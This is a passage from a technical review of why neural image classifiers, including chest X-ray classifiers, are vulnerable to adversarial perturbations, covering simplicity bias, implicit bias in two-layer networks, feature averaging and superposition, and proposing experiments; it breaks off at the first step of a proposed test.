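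Dataset size also seems to have opposite effects in different studies. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when training images were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. In the medical study, accuracy fell most on the small datasets. Small pixel changes leave a digit almost intact, so a small network trained on them learns something true about digits. The same may not hold for a knee ligament or a lung nodule, but the medical datasets also differed in many ways besides size.

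### Could an invisible pattern be real biology?

A pattern that no radiologist can see might still come from the disease. Air in the chest could slightly change the texture of the compressed lung, for example, and a network that averages over thousands of pixels could detect a difference too faint for the eye. The relabelling experiment cannot show whether a pattern comes from the disease, because its test images come from the same collection as its training images. If sicker patients are more often X-rayed on a portable machine, that machine's image noise predicts pneumothorax in both sets and would count as a useful feature in the experiment.

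Radiologists cannot settle the question by looking at what the network uses, either. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate maps of the pixels that most affected each network's loss, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). For chest X-rays, standard networks averaged 0.57 and adversarially trained networks with two sets of normalisation layers averaged 2.69. This is good evidence that robust networks rely more on signs radiologists already know, but a real sign that nobody had described before would also have received a low rating.

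Better evidence would come from changing the disease and the machine separately:

- X-ray the same patient on two machines within an hour. A pattern caused by the disease should appear in both images.
- X-ray patients on the same machine before and after the lung has re-expanded. The pattern should fade as the air disappears.
- Measure the amount of trapped air with CT. Among X-rays that look alike to radiologists, the pattern should be stronger where there is more air.
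- X-ray a plastic model of a chest. If the pattern appears there, the machine or its software produces it.

Accurate predictions at other hospitals would help too, though hospitals often share equipment and habits. If several methods learned the same pattern, as in the tests by Li and colleagues, it would be less likely to be an accident of one method, but this would not rule out the machine as its source. A pattern can also be predictive on average yet misleading for particular patients, as the photographs in *Natural Jammers* (2026) illustrate, so its errors would need to be checked against an independent diagnosis.

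Even a pattern that passed every test would be non-robust, because a change of a few grey levels could reverse it. That change could come from an attacker or from new image-processing software. A hospital could reasonably use such a pattern where it controls the files and the machines, but it would have to test the pattern again whenever either changed.

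## How ordinary training arrives at fragile solutions

In Nakkiran's task with black and white images, a simple classifier withstood large changes to every pixel, but a deep network became fragile once it had memorised the wrong labels. Training did not produce a robust solution even though the data allowed one. A network with millions of weights can fit 1,000 X-rays in countless ways, and the training method determines which solution results. Researchers call a training method's tendency towards one kind of solution implicit bias, because the loss function does not specify it. They have mostly studied it to explain why networks do well on new data, but several groups have now proved, for small networks and artificial data, that the same bias can make networks easy to attack.

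### Simple rules first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, explained it with the example of a network that has to tell white swans from bears. A single cut-off on colour gives the right answer except for polar bears, while shape is almost always right but takes a more complicated rule. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with that feature alone.

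One test of how strong the bias is used images made by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a lorry. One network reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. But four standard architectures trained on the stacked images reached 100% using only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random did not change their answers.

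The team also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. In each input, one number separates the classes with a single cut-off, a second separates them with two cut-offs, and the rest are noise. Gradient descent weights the first number roughly $\sqrt d$ times as heavily as the second, where $d$ is the input dimension.

A classifier that ignores predictive features is easier to attack. If $d$ features all indicate the class and the network uses all of them, an attacker has to change many at once, which takes an L2 change on the order of $\sqrt d$. If the network uses only one feature, a change that doesn't grow with $d$ is enough. The bias toward simple features can also reduce clean accuracy. When the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex features were always right, networks stayed at about 95% accuracy.

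Simple features are not necessarily fragile, however. The digit in the stacked images is bright and easy to see. Simplicity bias therefore explains why a network neglects additional evidence better than it explains why a network relies on patterns nobody can see. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, also pointed out that the evidence for this bias came from partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. The training method matters too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. On clustered data, gradient descent learned a linear rule, while Adam learned a nonlinear rule closer to the best possible one. Shah and colleagues had found extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers, so the effect of switching optimisers probably depends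 on the data.

### Small weights and nearby boundaries

More exact results exist for two-layer networks of the form

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training keeps enlarging the weights, because larger scores lower the loss. The network's answers depend only on the proportions between the weights, and these settle down. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that with very small steps the proportions approach a point that meets the first-order conditions for solving

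$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every training example } i .$$

Training tends towards small weights that still give each example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, these weights give the boundary farthest from the data in the L2 norm, which is also the most robust one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that in a two-layer network, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the data.

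Their example has $d$ training inputs. Input $i$ is zero everywhere except at position $i$, where it equals $\sqrt d$, and half the inputs belong to each class. A network with one hidden unit per input can classify them in two ways:

- **With thresholds.** Unit $j$ responds only when number $j$ exceeds $\sqrt d/2$. Changing the answer takes an L2 change of at least $\sqrt d/2$, or 50 for $d=10{,}000$.
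- **Without thresholds.** Unit $j$ responds as soon as number $j$ is above zero. The squared weights now sum to 10,001 instead of 20,004, and every training score is still exactly 1.

An attacker can exploit the missing thresholds by raising each of the 5,000 numbers that belong to the other class by 0.04. Each corresponding unit then contributes 0.0004 to the wrong side, for a total of 2, which moves the score from 1 to −1. The L2 size of this change is $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.8, however large $d$ is. Many tiny contributions add up, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, and here the pressure towards small weights removes the thresholds that would have blocked them.

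Vardi and colleagues proved that every solution of the kind that training moves toward has this weakness if the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and there are not too many of them. In experiments with larger datasets, a single small change still fooled the network on at least 92% of the training points. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would apply to new inputs.

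*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to new inputs. The data form $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length $\sqrt d$. The trained network classifies almost all new inputs correctly, yet an L2 change on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ makes it misclassify them, while another two-layer network could withstand changes of $\sqrt d/8$. The result holds for any width, so a network can have as many weights as Bubeck and Sellke's law requires and still be fragile. The change depends only on the cluster centres, so the same one works on nearly every input and on every network that training might reach. This would explain transfer between networks without assuming that their architectures are similar.

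The theorem applies only to tight clusters. For $d=10{,}000$, $k=10$ and exactly orthogonal centres, the noise in each coordinate can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.027, while the coordinates of the centres are typically about 1 in size.

### Many patterns averaged into one

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked out what each hidden unit learns on data of this kind. Each input is $x=\mu_j+\xi$, where $\mu_j$ is one of $k$ exactly orthogonal centres of length $\sqrt d$ and $\xi$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each number. Some of the clusters form the positive class $J_+$ and the others the negative class $J_-$, in roughly equal numbers. The network has $m$ units that add to the score and $m$ that subtract from it:

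$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{+,r}\cdot x+b_{+,r})-\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{-,r}\cdot x+b_{-,r}).$$

Only the weights $w$ and $b$ change during training, and they start very close to zero. After enough steps of gradient descent, every positive unit has almost the same weights,

$$w_{+,r}\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j ,$$

and every negative unit has the corresponding sum for $J_-$. The factor $\lambda$ grows slowly with training time. No unit specialises in a single cluster. Each one responds to the average of all the patterns in its class.

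The proof follows the weights through training:

1. The starting weights are so small that, after the first step, each training example activates all the units on its own side.
2. An example's influence on the next step depends on its score. The scores of all the examples stay nearly equal, so every cluster has nearly the same influence.
3. The share of each centre therefore grows at the same rate in every unit, and no unit comes to favour one cluster over another.

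Take $d=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, with five clusters in each class, and ignore the noise. An input from positive cluster 1 contains one full measure of $\mu_1$, so its score is $\lambda$. An attacker subtracts a tenth of each positive centre and adds a tenth of each negative one. The positive patterns now add up to $1-0.5=0.5$, the negative ones also add up to 0.5, and the score is zero. The L2 size of the change is

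$$0.1\times\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=\sqrt{d/k}\approx 32 .$$

The altered input still contains 90% of its own pattern and only 10% of any pattern from the other class. A network that checked for each pattern separately would be far from changing its answer. To fool it, an attacker would have to replace half of $\mu_1$ with half of a negative centre, a change with an L2 length of about 71. Ordinary input noise has a length of about 100, three times that of the attack on the averaged network, but it typically changes the score by less than 3%.

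| L2 change for $d=10{,}000$, $k=10$ | Averaged patterns | Separate patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, ignoring constants | $\sqrt{d/k}\approx 32$ | $\sqrt d=100$ |
| Worked example without noise | Fooled at 32 | Fooled at 71 |
| Constants in the proofs | Fooled at 126 | Safe up to 10 |

The constants in the proofs are too loose to separate the two networks below about 1,600 clusters. The theorem also assumes that $d$ is at least on the order of $k^{10}$, which is 10 billion for ten clusters. The numbers above therefore illustrate the scaling, but the theorem does not cover them.

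Averaging ten clusters makes a network about three times easier to fool, and making it ten times easier would take about 100 clusters. In the CIFAR-10 measurements that Fawzi and colleagues cited, a standard network was about ten times easier to fool than an adversarially trained one. Averaging could explain that gap by itself only if each class contained many distinct patterns.

In simulations with 3,072 numbers per input, averaging appeared with both 1,000 and 50,000 examples. It depended on small starting weights and a small step size. The centres did not have to be exactly orthogonal, but the largest cosine tested between two centres was 0.009. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, so the simulations provide little evidence about patterns that overlap substantially.

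Feature averaging is another possible origin of non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues looked for fragile patterns in the images themselves. In feature averaging, each pattern in the data is robust, but the network makes a fragile feature by adding them.

### Finer labels

Li and colleagues proved that training on the cluster labels gives a robust classifier. The network learns to predict which of $k$ clusters an input belongs to, and summing its probabilities over the positive clusters and over the negative clusters gives the original binary prediction. Gradient descent aligns each unit with the centre of a single cluster, and the combined classifier withstands changes on the order of $\sqrt d$. Finer labels do not guarantee this outcome, since the team also constructed a network that identifies every cluster correctly and is still as fragile as the averaged one. Implicit bias steers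 training away from that network, although the same bias causes fragility when the labels are merged.

To test on real images, they split CIFAR-10 into its first five classes and its last five, which puts cats with aeroplanes and dogs with lorries. They split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into odd and even. On each dataset they trained one ResNet18 on the two merged labels and another on all ten, then attacked both with PGD on the two-class task. The network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets, in both the L2 norm and the maximum norm. They published these results only as curves and did not report results under the stronger AutoAttack.

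Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train on all ten labels, yet the standard one on *RobustBench* has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a perturbation size of 8/255. So training on ten labels may be better than training on two but still leave nearly all of the fragility. Networks could still be averaging within a class, for instance across different kinds of cat, but the experiment did not test this.

Other studies of finer labels measured different outcomes. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), networks learned two broad classes of handwritten characters, each made of four subclasses. Finer labels improved accuracy on small datasets and in larger networks, while the broad labels did better with more data or fewer weights. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) measured robustness to distribution shift. Pretraining on all 1,000 ImageNet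 classes gave the most robustness, merging them into 232 reduced it only slightly, and pretraining with even five classes was better than none.

Changing the network may work where finer labels are unavailable. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version. On clustered data, the units then tended to learn separate subclass centres from the merged labels alone.

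Medical labels often have the structure the theorem describes. "Abnormal" on a chest X-ray can cover a pneumothorax, pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. If averaging occurs here too, a network trained on "abnormal" would be easier to attack than one trained on the separate findings. An attacker could change the lung edge only slightly while also slightly weakening the signs of every other condition. This is a hypothesis, since Li and colleagues proved their theorem for artificial clusters and tested it on photographs and digits. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) also studies known classes with hidden subclasses, but its "robust accuracy" means accuracy on the worst subclass, not accuracy under attack.

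Real diagnoses also fit the model imperfectly, because a patient can have pneumonia and an enlarged heart at once, whereas each input in the theorem belongs to one cluster. To test fairly whether finer labels improve robustness, researchers could train the same network on the same X-rays, once with the label "abnormal" and once with the separate findings. They would then compare how robustly each version distinguishes normal from abnormal X-rays, at similar clean accuracy. A third network could be trained with the abnormal X-rays split at random into as many groups as there are findings. If it gained as much robustness as the network trained on real findings, the gain would come from the number of labels rather than their medical meaning.

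### What adversarial training learns

Adversarial training also separated the clusters in Li and colleagues' simulations, though less cleanly than finer labels did. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved how it can change the features a network learns. Their images consist of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature $u$ of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust feature $v$, such as a faint texture. A two-layer convolutional network develops weights of the form $w\approx A\,u+B\,v$. Early in ordinary training, the two parts grow in proportion to

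$$A^2\sum_p\alpha_p^3\qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2\sum_p\beta_p^3 ,$$

where $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ are the strengths of the features in each patch. The cubes come from a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero.

In the simulation, one patch had a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen had non-robust features of strength 1. The cubed strengths sum to 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust ones, so the non-robust part grows faster. By the time the network classifies the training images well, it has hardly learned the robust feature, and the remaining loss is too small to drive much further learning. This outcome depends on the assumed strengths. At a strength of 2.5, the robust feature's sum would be 15.6, and it would grow slightly faster than the non-robust part.

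Adversarial training on the same data has two phases. The attacker can change each number by up to 1.2, enough to cancel a feature of strength 1 but not one of strength 2. At first, the network has learned so little that its gradients are tiny. The one-step attack therefore has almost no effect, and the non-robust part grows as before. Once that part is large, the attack cancels it in every training image and it stops growing. The robust part keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, the change came after about 150 passes through the data. Until then, clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

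The same pattern appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Li and Li tracked the two kinds of feature using images rebuilt from the internal responses of a standard network and an adversarially trained one. This makes the test somewhat circular, because a new standard network should do well on images rebuilt from an earlier standard network's responses.

Shah and colleagues found less benefit. On their artificial data, adversarial training made networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still used none of the complex ones. This is compatible with Li and Li's result, because the robust and non-robust features in their model are equally simple and differ only in strength and number. Adversarial training may shift a network from one simple pattern to another but do little to make it learn a complex one.

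For a pneumothorax, the assumption that matters most is that the robust feature is too strong for the attacker to cancel. In the proof, adversarial training preserves the feature for this reason. If the lung edge is so faint that a change within the attacker's budget can erase it, adversarial training would instead stop the network from learning the edge.

The theory is more complete for linear classifiers. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that adversarial training of a logistic classifier approaches the direction with the largest margin under worst-case changes to the input. An earlier proof required step sizes on the order of $e^{-\sqrt d}$, or about $10^{-97}$ for a 224 × 224 X-ray if the unknown constant is 1. But this setting cannot explain why ordinary training goes wrong because, as Li and Li point out, ordinary training of a linear classifier already reaches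 the robust solution when the classes are normally distributed and the changes are measured in the L2 norm.

### From two layers to a hospital network

Unlike the theorems about random weights, these proofs describe trained networks, but only ones with two layers, while diagnostic networks have dozens. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by training one two-layer classifier on the internal responses of a pretrained ResNet18 and another on those of CLIP. With merged labels, the units again averaged the class patterns. This shows averaging in the final layers of a deep model. The number of grey levels by which an attacker must change the pixels still depends on how the earlier layers turn that change into a change in those responses.

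Another difference is that hospitals often begin with a network pretrained on photographs, whose weights are far from zero and already separate many patterns. Such weights break an assumption of the averaging theorem, and larger starting weights weakened averaging in the simulations. The result of Frei and colleagues holds for any starting weights, but it describes the limit of endless training. To approach that limit, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far longer than anyone would train a diagnostic network.

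The assumption that fits X-rays worst is that the classes are far apart. In the worked example, any two centres are 141 apart. Two X-rays of the same patient, with and without a pneumothorax, might differ mainly by a faint line. If the line covers 400 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 10 grey levels, its L2 size is about 0.78, which is smaller than shifting every pixel by one grey level. If a classifier labels both X-rays correctly, a change of about 0.39 is enough to flip its label on at least one of them. Frei and colleagues chose well-separated clusters because they wanted to show that training fails to find a robust network even when one exists, and without separation none would exist.

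## How crowded internal representations create weaknesses

A network that avoids feature averaging and keeps its patterns separate can still run out of room. A layer with 512 units may have to represent thousands of features, from the edge of a lung to a pacemaker wire. It can do so if the features overlap slightly inside the layer, an arrangement called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks and suggested that attackers could exploit the overlaps.

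### How features share a layer

For a given X-ray, the outputs of a layer's $m$ units form a list of numbers $h$. Research on superposition usually assumes that each feature has its own direction in this $m$-dimensional space and that $h$ is their sum:

$$h=\sum_i a_i f_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in the X-ray. The next layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto its direction:

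$$f_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but at most $m$ directions can be perpendicular to each other. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with $m$. Two random directions in 400 dimensions, for example, typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$.

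Small overlaps do little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most images. Two sparse features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, can even share one dimension, $h=a_1-a_2$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, unless both are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer, whereas a linear readout always misses at least half of each feature's variance.

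Now suppose that 100 other features each overlap the lung-edge feature by 0.05, and that the next layer ignores any lung-edge reading below 0.3. If an ordinary X-ray contains five of them at full strength, they add $5\times0.05=0.25$ to the reading, which the network ignores. An attacker instead raises all 100 by 0.1:

$$100\times0.05\times0.1=0.5 .$$

The network now detects a lung edge at half strength where there is none. Pushes of the same size but with random signs would move the reading by only about 0.05. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, applied to internal features instead of pixels.

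How much the overlaps help the attacker depends on what limits the attack. If each feature can change by at most 0.1, the attacker can move the lung-edge reading by 0.1 without the overlaps and by 0.6 with them. The overlaps help much less if the only limit is on the L2 length of the whole change. The 100 pushes together have an L2 length of 1, and an attacker allowed that length could raise the lung-edge feature itself by 1. Using the overlaps as well would increase the effect only to $\sqrt{1+100\times0.05^2}\approx1.12$. A real attacker changes pixels, so the benefit depends on how the earlier layers turn pixel changes into feature changes.

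### Vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues studied networks that squeeze a list of features $x$ through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, so $W^\top W$ contains the overlap between every pair of features. When the features were sparse, the networks stored more of them than they had hidden units, and attacks did over three times as much damage as in a network without superposition. More training data would solve the problem in Schmidt and colleagues' model but not this one, because overlapping directions remain the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the fragility of real networks superposition explains.

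Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in from 100% to 10% of inputs. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 gives the number of stored features per dimension. The attacker could change each input by 10% of the average input norm. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them and the attack increased the reconstruction error more.

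The one exception was at about two features per dimension, where vulnerability dipped before rising again. At that ratio, the features form antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Gorton and Lewis did not establish the cause of the dip, but they conjectured that how the features overlap matters, as well as how much.

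Making features rarer changes the data as well as the packing. Gorton and Lewis argued that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, since an input with fewer active features gives an attacker fewer gradients to follow. They also trained networks on the same data with half of the examples attacked. These networks stored fewer features and were less vulnerable, and in the pair of networks compared in detail, the adversarially trained one had half the average overlap. But many were more robust than expected from their level of packing, so adversarial training must have changed something besides packing. The networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so vulnerability here means a larger reconstruction error.

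### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that adversarial training might reduce packing by removing non-robust features. Its author, Adam Elimadi, tested this on the same toy network, but made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6.0 and 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the standard network kept all 100.

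The chosen amplitudes largely determine this result. When each feature is present in 10% of inputs, a typical input contains three strong features with values near 5.7 and seven weak ones near 0.19. The attacker's budget, 10% of the average input norm, is then about 0.9 in the L2 norm. Erasing all seven weak features requires a change of only about 0.5, while the whole budget can change one strong feature by about a sixth. The weak features also contribute almost nothing to the loss, which depends on squared errors. Losing all 70 at full strength would add $70\times0.2^2=2.8$ to the loss, compared with $6^2=36$ for a single strong feature.

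The network therefore gained little by keeping features that the attacker could erase. A more informative experiment would raise the weak amplitude gradually from 0.2 towards 6.0 and record the amplitude at which the network begins to keep the weak features. The result is also weak evidence about non-robust features that are highly informative, like the faint texture that predicted pneumothorax better than the lung edge did. When all 100 features had the same amplitude, adversarial training still made the network drop more of them than standard training did, so this part of the finding does not depend on the amplitudes being different. But Elimadi tested only a range of sparsity levels in which the effect was consistent.

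The paper's further claim that the dropped features had the most harmful overlaps is less certain. It defines the overlap matrix as $WW^\top$, which, with 20 hidden units and 100 features, is a 20 × 20 matrix comparing hidden units. The overlaps between features are in the 100 × 100 matrix $W^\top W$. The formula may be a misprint, because the paper then averages the overlaps separately for kept and dropped features, which is impossible with only 20 rows. Even with the right matrix, the comparison is doubtful because each dropped feature has a direction of length below 0.01. Elimadi rescaled these directions to length 1 before measuring their overlaps, which mostly amplifies the small values that remained after training. The count of 70 is unaffected because it uses only the lengths of the columns.

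### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) moved from reconstruction to classification in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The correct answer can therefore be recalculated after every attack, which is impossible for a chest X-ray. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$ and scores each of $k$ classes by projecting the result onto a class direction $w_c$. If $k$ is larger than $m$, the class directions must overlap.

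A change $\delta$ to the input moves the score of class $b$ relative to class $a$ by $(w_b-w_a)^\top W_e\delta$. For a given L2 length, the most damaging change is therefore

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_b-w_a).$$

Each input number changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and $w_b-w_a$. Evidence for a third class can therefore change too, although it is irrelevant to the choice between $a$ and $b$. The changes PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, compared with 0.00 for random directions. That agreement is weak evidence for superposition. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient near the boundary between two classes is given by the same formula whether or not the directions overlap.

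The experiments that varied the crowding are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone cannot explain this drop, since a network with ten classes and five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy.

Stevinson and colleagues also used overlaps to explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's internal directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. They trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions, starting from different random weights. When the input numbers varied independently, the networks arranged their classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks converged on nearly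 the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to useful patterns that networks share. In these experiments, the networks also had to store those patterns in a similar arrangement.

The team then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. These networks split an image into patches and combine information across them. The team inserted a layer with 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the final scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much it changed the scores of the eight classes not directly involved, and correlated these changes with those predicted from the overlaps.

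| Dimensions for 10 classes | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted pushes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects of an attack well when the layer is crowded. But reducing the mean overlap by four-fifths raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points, while clean accuracy rose by more than 30. With the most crowded layer, about 20% of the images a network had classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 15% with the least crowded layer. Stevinson and colleagues took the small change in accuracy under attack as evidence that low capacity is not the cause of fragility. It is equally good evidence that crowding in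 the last layer is not the main cause in these networks. Crowding in earlier layers could still be the main cause, but they did not vary it.

Crowding can also arise without a narrow layer. When the team increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Tanay and Griffin had recommended the same kind of penalty to keep a linear boundary from tilting towards the data, so the penalty's effect on robustness may depend on the network.

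### Measuring superposition in ResNet18

In a trained image classifier, nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network trained to describe a layer's activity $h$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The dictionary has several times as many directions $d_i$ as the layer has units. A penalty on the strengths $z_i$, or a rule that only the $k$ largest may be non-zero, keeps most strengths at zero. Ideally, one direction would represent the lung edge and another a pacemaker wire.

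Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four versions of ResNet18, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When the autoencoders used 8, 16 or 32 active directions, reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks. They interpreted this as a sign of less superposition, since a small number of directions can describe a layer more accurately when it has fewer features and fewer are active at once.

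Reconstruction error is only a proxy, because a layer can be easy to reconstruct for other reasons. If a layer's 512 units were so correlated that their activity varied along only ten perpendicular directions, ten dictionary entries would reconstruct it perfectly. Adversarial training could simplify a layer's activity in this way without reducing any overlaps. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activity before comparing them, but this does not remove correlations between units. Sparse autoencoders are also unreliable guides to the true features. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often find substantially different features.

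PGD attacks also raised the average number of active dictionary directions in the last stage of ResNet18, from 126 on ordinary images to 351, as expected if attackers push many features at once. Under FGSM, the average was 128. Gorton and Lewis did not report a figure for random noise of the same size, so some of the rise under PGD could be a general response to unfamiliar images.

The main evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They calculated each dictionary direction's share $p_i$ of the total activity and combined the shares into an effective number of features:

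$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Two features with equal shares give $F=2$, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. A layer with $N$ units is in superposition if $F$ exceeds $N$.

If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should lower $F$. It lowered $F$ by up to 60% when networks sorted images of digits or clothing into ten classes, but raised it to as much as twice its original value when there were only two classes. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones, though the rise disappeared when the network was only a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues concluded that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it does not. It would probably add features to a large network trained to sort X-rays into two classes.

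This finding shows that networks can become robust without reducing superposition, but superposition could still be a cause of fragility. Adversarial training might make each feature harder to change, and this might outweigh the harm from extra overlaps. A doubling of $F$ also need not mean superposition, because $F$ could still be smaller than the number of units.

Gorton and Lewis could not adjust superposition directly in ResNet18, but *Superposition Without Interference?*, a study of language models, describes a way to train features to be almost perpendicular. Researchers could then change one feature with less effect on the others. The study does not show whether this would also make a network harder to attack.

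### Distances between classes

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, explain fragility by the distances between images inside the network, not by overlaps between features. In their account, ordinary training leaves the images of each class too spread out and too close to other classes, so a small change can carry an image across the boundary. They trained one layer at a time with the loss

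$$\left|\frac{D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{within}}}-\alpha\right|+\beta L ,$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ and $D_{\text{within}}$ measure the squared distances between images of different classes and of the same class. The target ratio $\alpha$ is slightly above 1, $L$ is the usual cross-entropy, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

On handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, these networks were about as accurate as conventionally trained ones and lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise. The evidence for robustness is limited because the main experiments did not include stronger attacks such as PGD or AutoAttack. The networks also use a nonlinear step that flattens out for large inputs, which can shrink gradients and weaken an attack without making the network safer. Layer-by-layer training also changes much more than the distances, so the comparison does not isolate the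 effect of the distances.

The two accounts agree in part. Ren and colleagues found that the centres of their classes were roughly perpendicular, as they would also be in a network whose class directions do not overlap. But nearly perpendicular class directions did not prevent attacks on Stevinson's transformers. Wide gaps between classes in a deep layer help only if the earlier layers do not amplify a small pixel change enough to cross them.

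The ResNet18 result has another possible explanation. Ren's networks concentrated their activity in fewer directions than conventionally trained networks did, which makes the activity easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct. If adversarial training also concentrates activity, the reconstruction error would fall even if the overlaps stayed the same.

### What a medical test would involve

No one appears to have tested either account on a medical classifier. The closest work is *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), which examines four chest X-ray encoders, networks that turn an X-ray into a list of numbers for a small classifier to use. It measures how much adversarial changes and image corruptions change those numbers and worsen classification, but not whether features overlap. Sparse autoencoders could be used for such a test, and they have already been applied to radiology. *CXR-LanIC* (2025),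 which presents an interpretable chest X-ray classifier, cites a 2024 study by Abdulaal and colleagues that used them to generate radiology reports.

A pneumothorax classifier has two classes, so the decision at its final layer depends on a single direction, $w_1-w_0$, with no other class direction to overlap with. Any harmful overlap would have to be in earlier layers, between the lung edge and features such as ribs, skin folds and tubes. Results from the toy networks suggest that features present in few X-rays, which would include many signs of disease, are the most likely to share directions.

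A test could have four steps:

1. Train the same network on the same X-rays several times, adding a penalty that pushes the feature directions in one hidden layer apart. Train a control group with an equally strong penalty on random directions.
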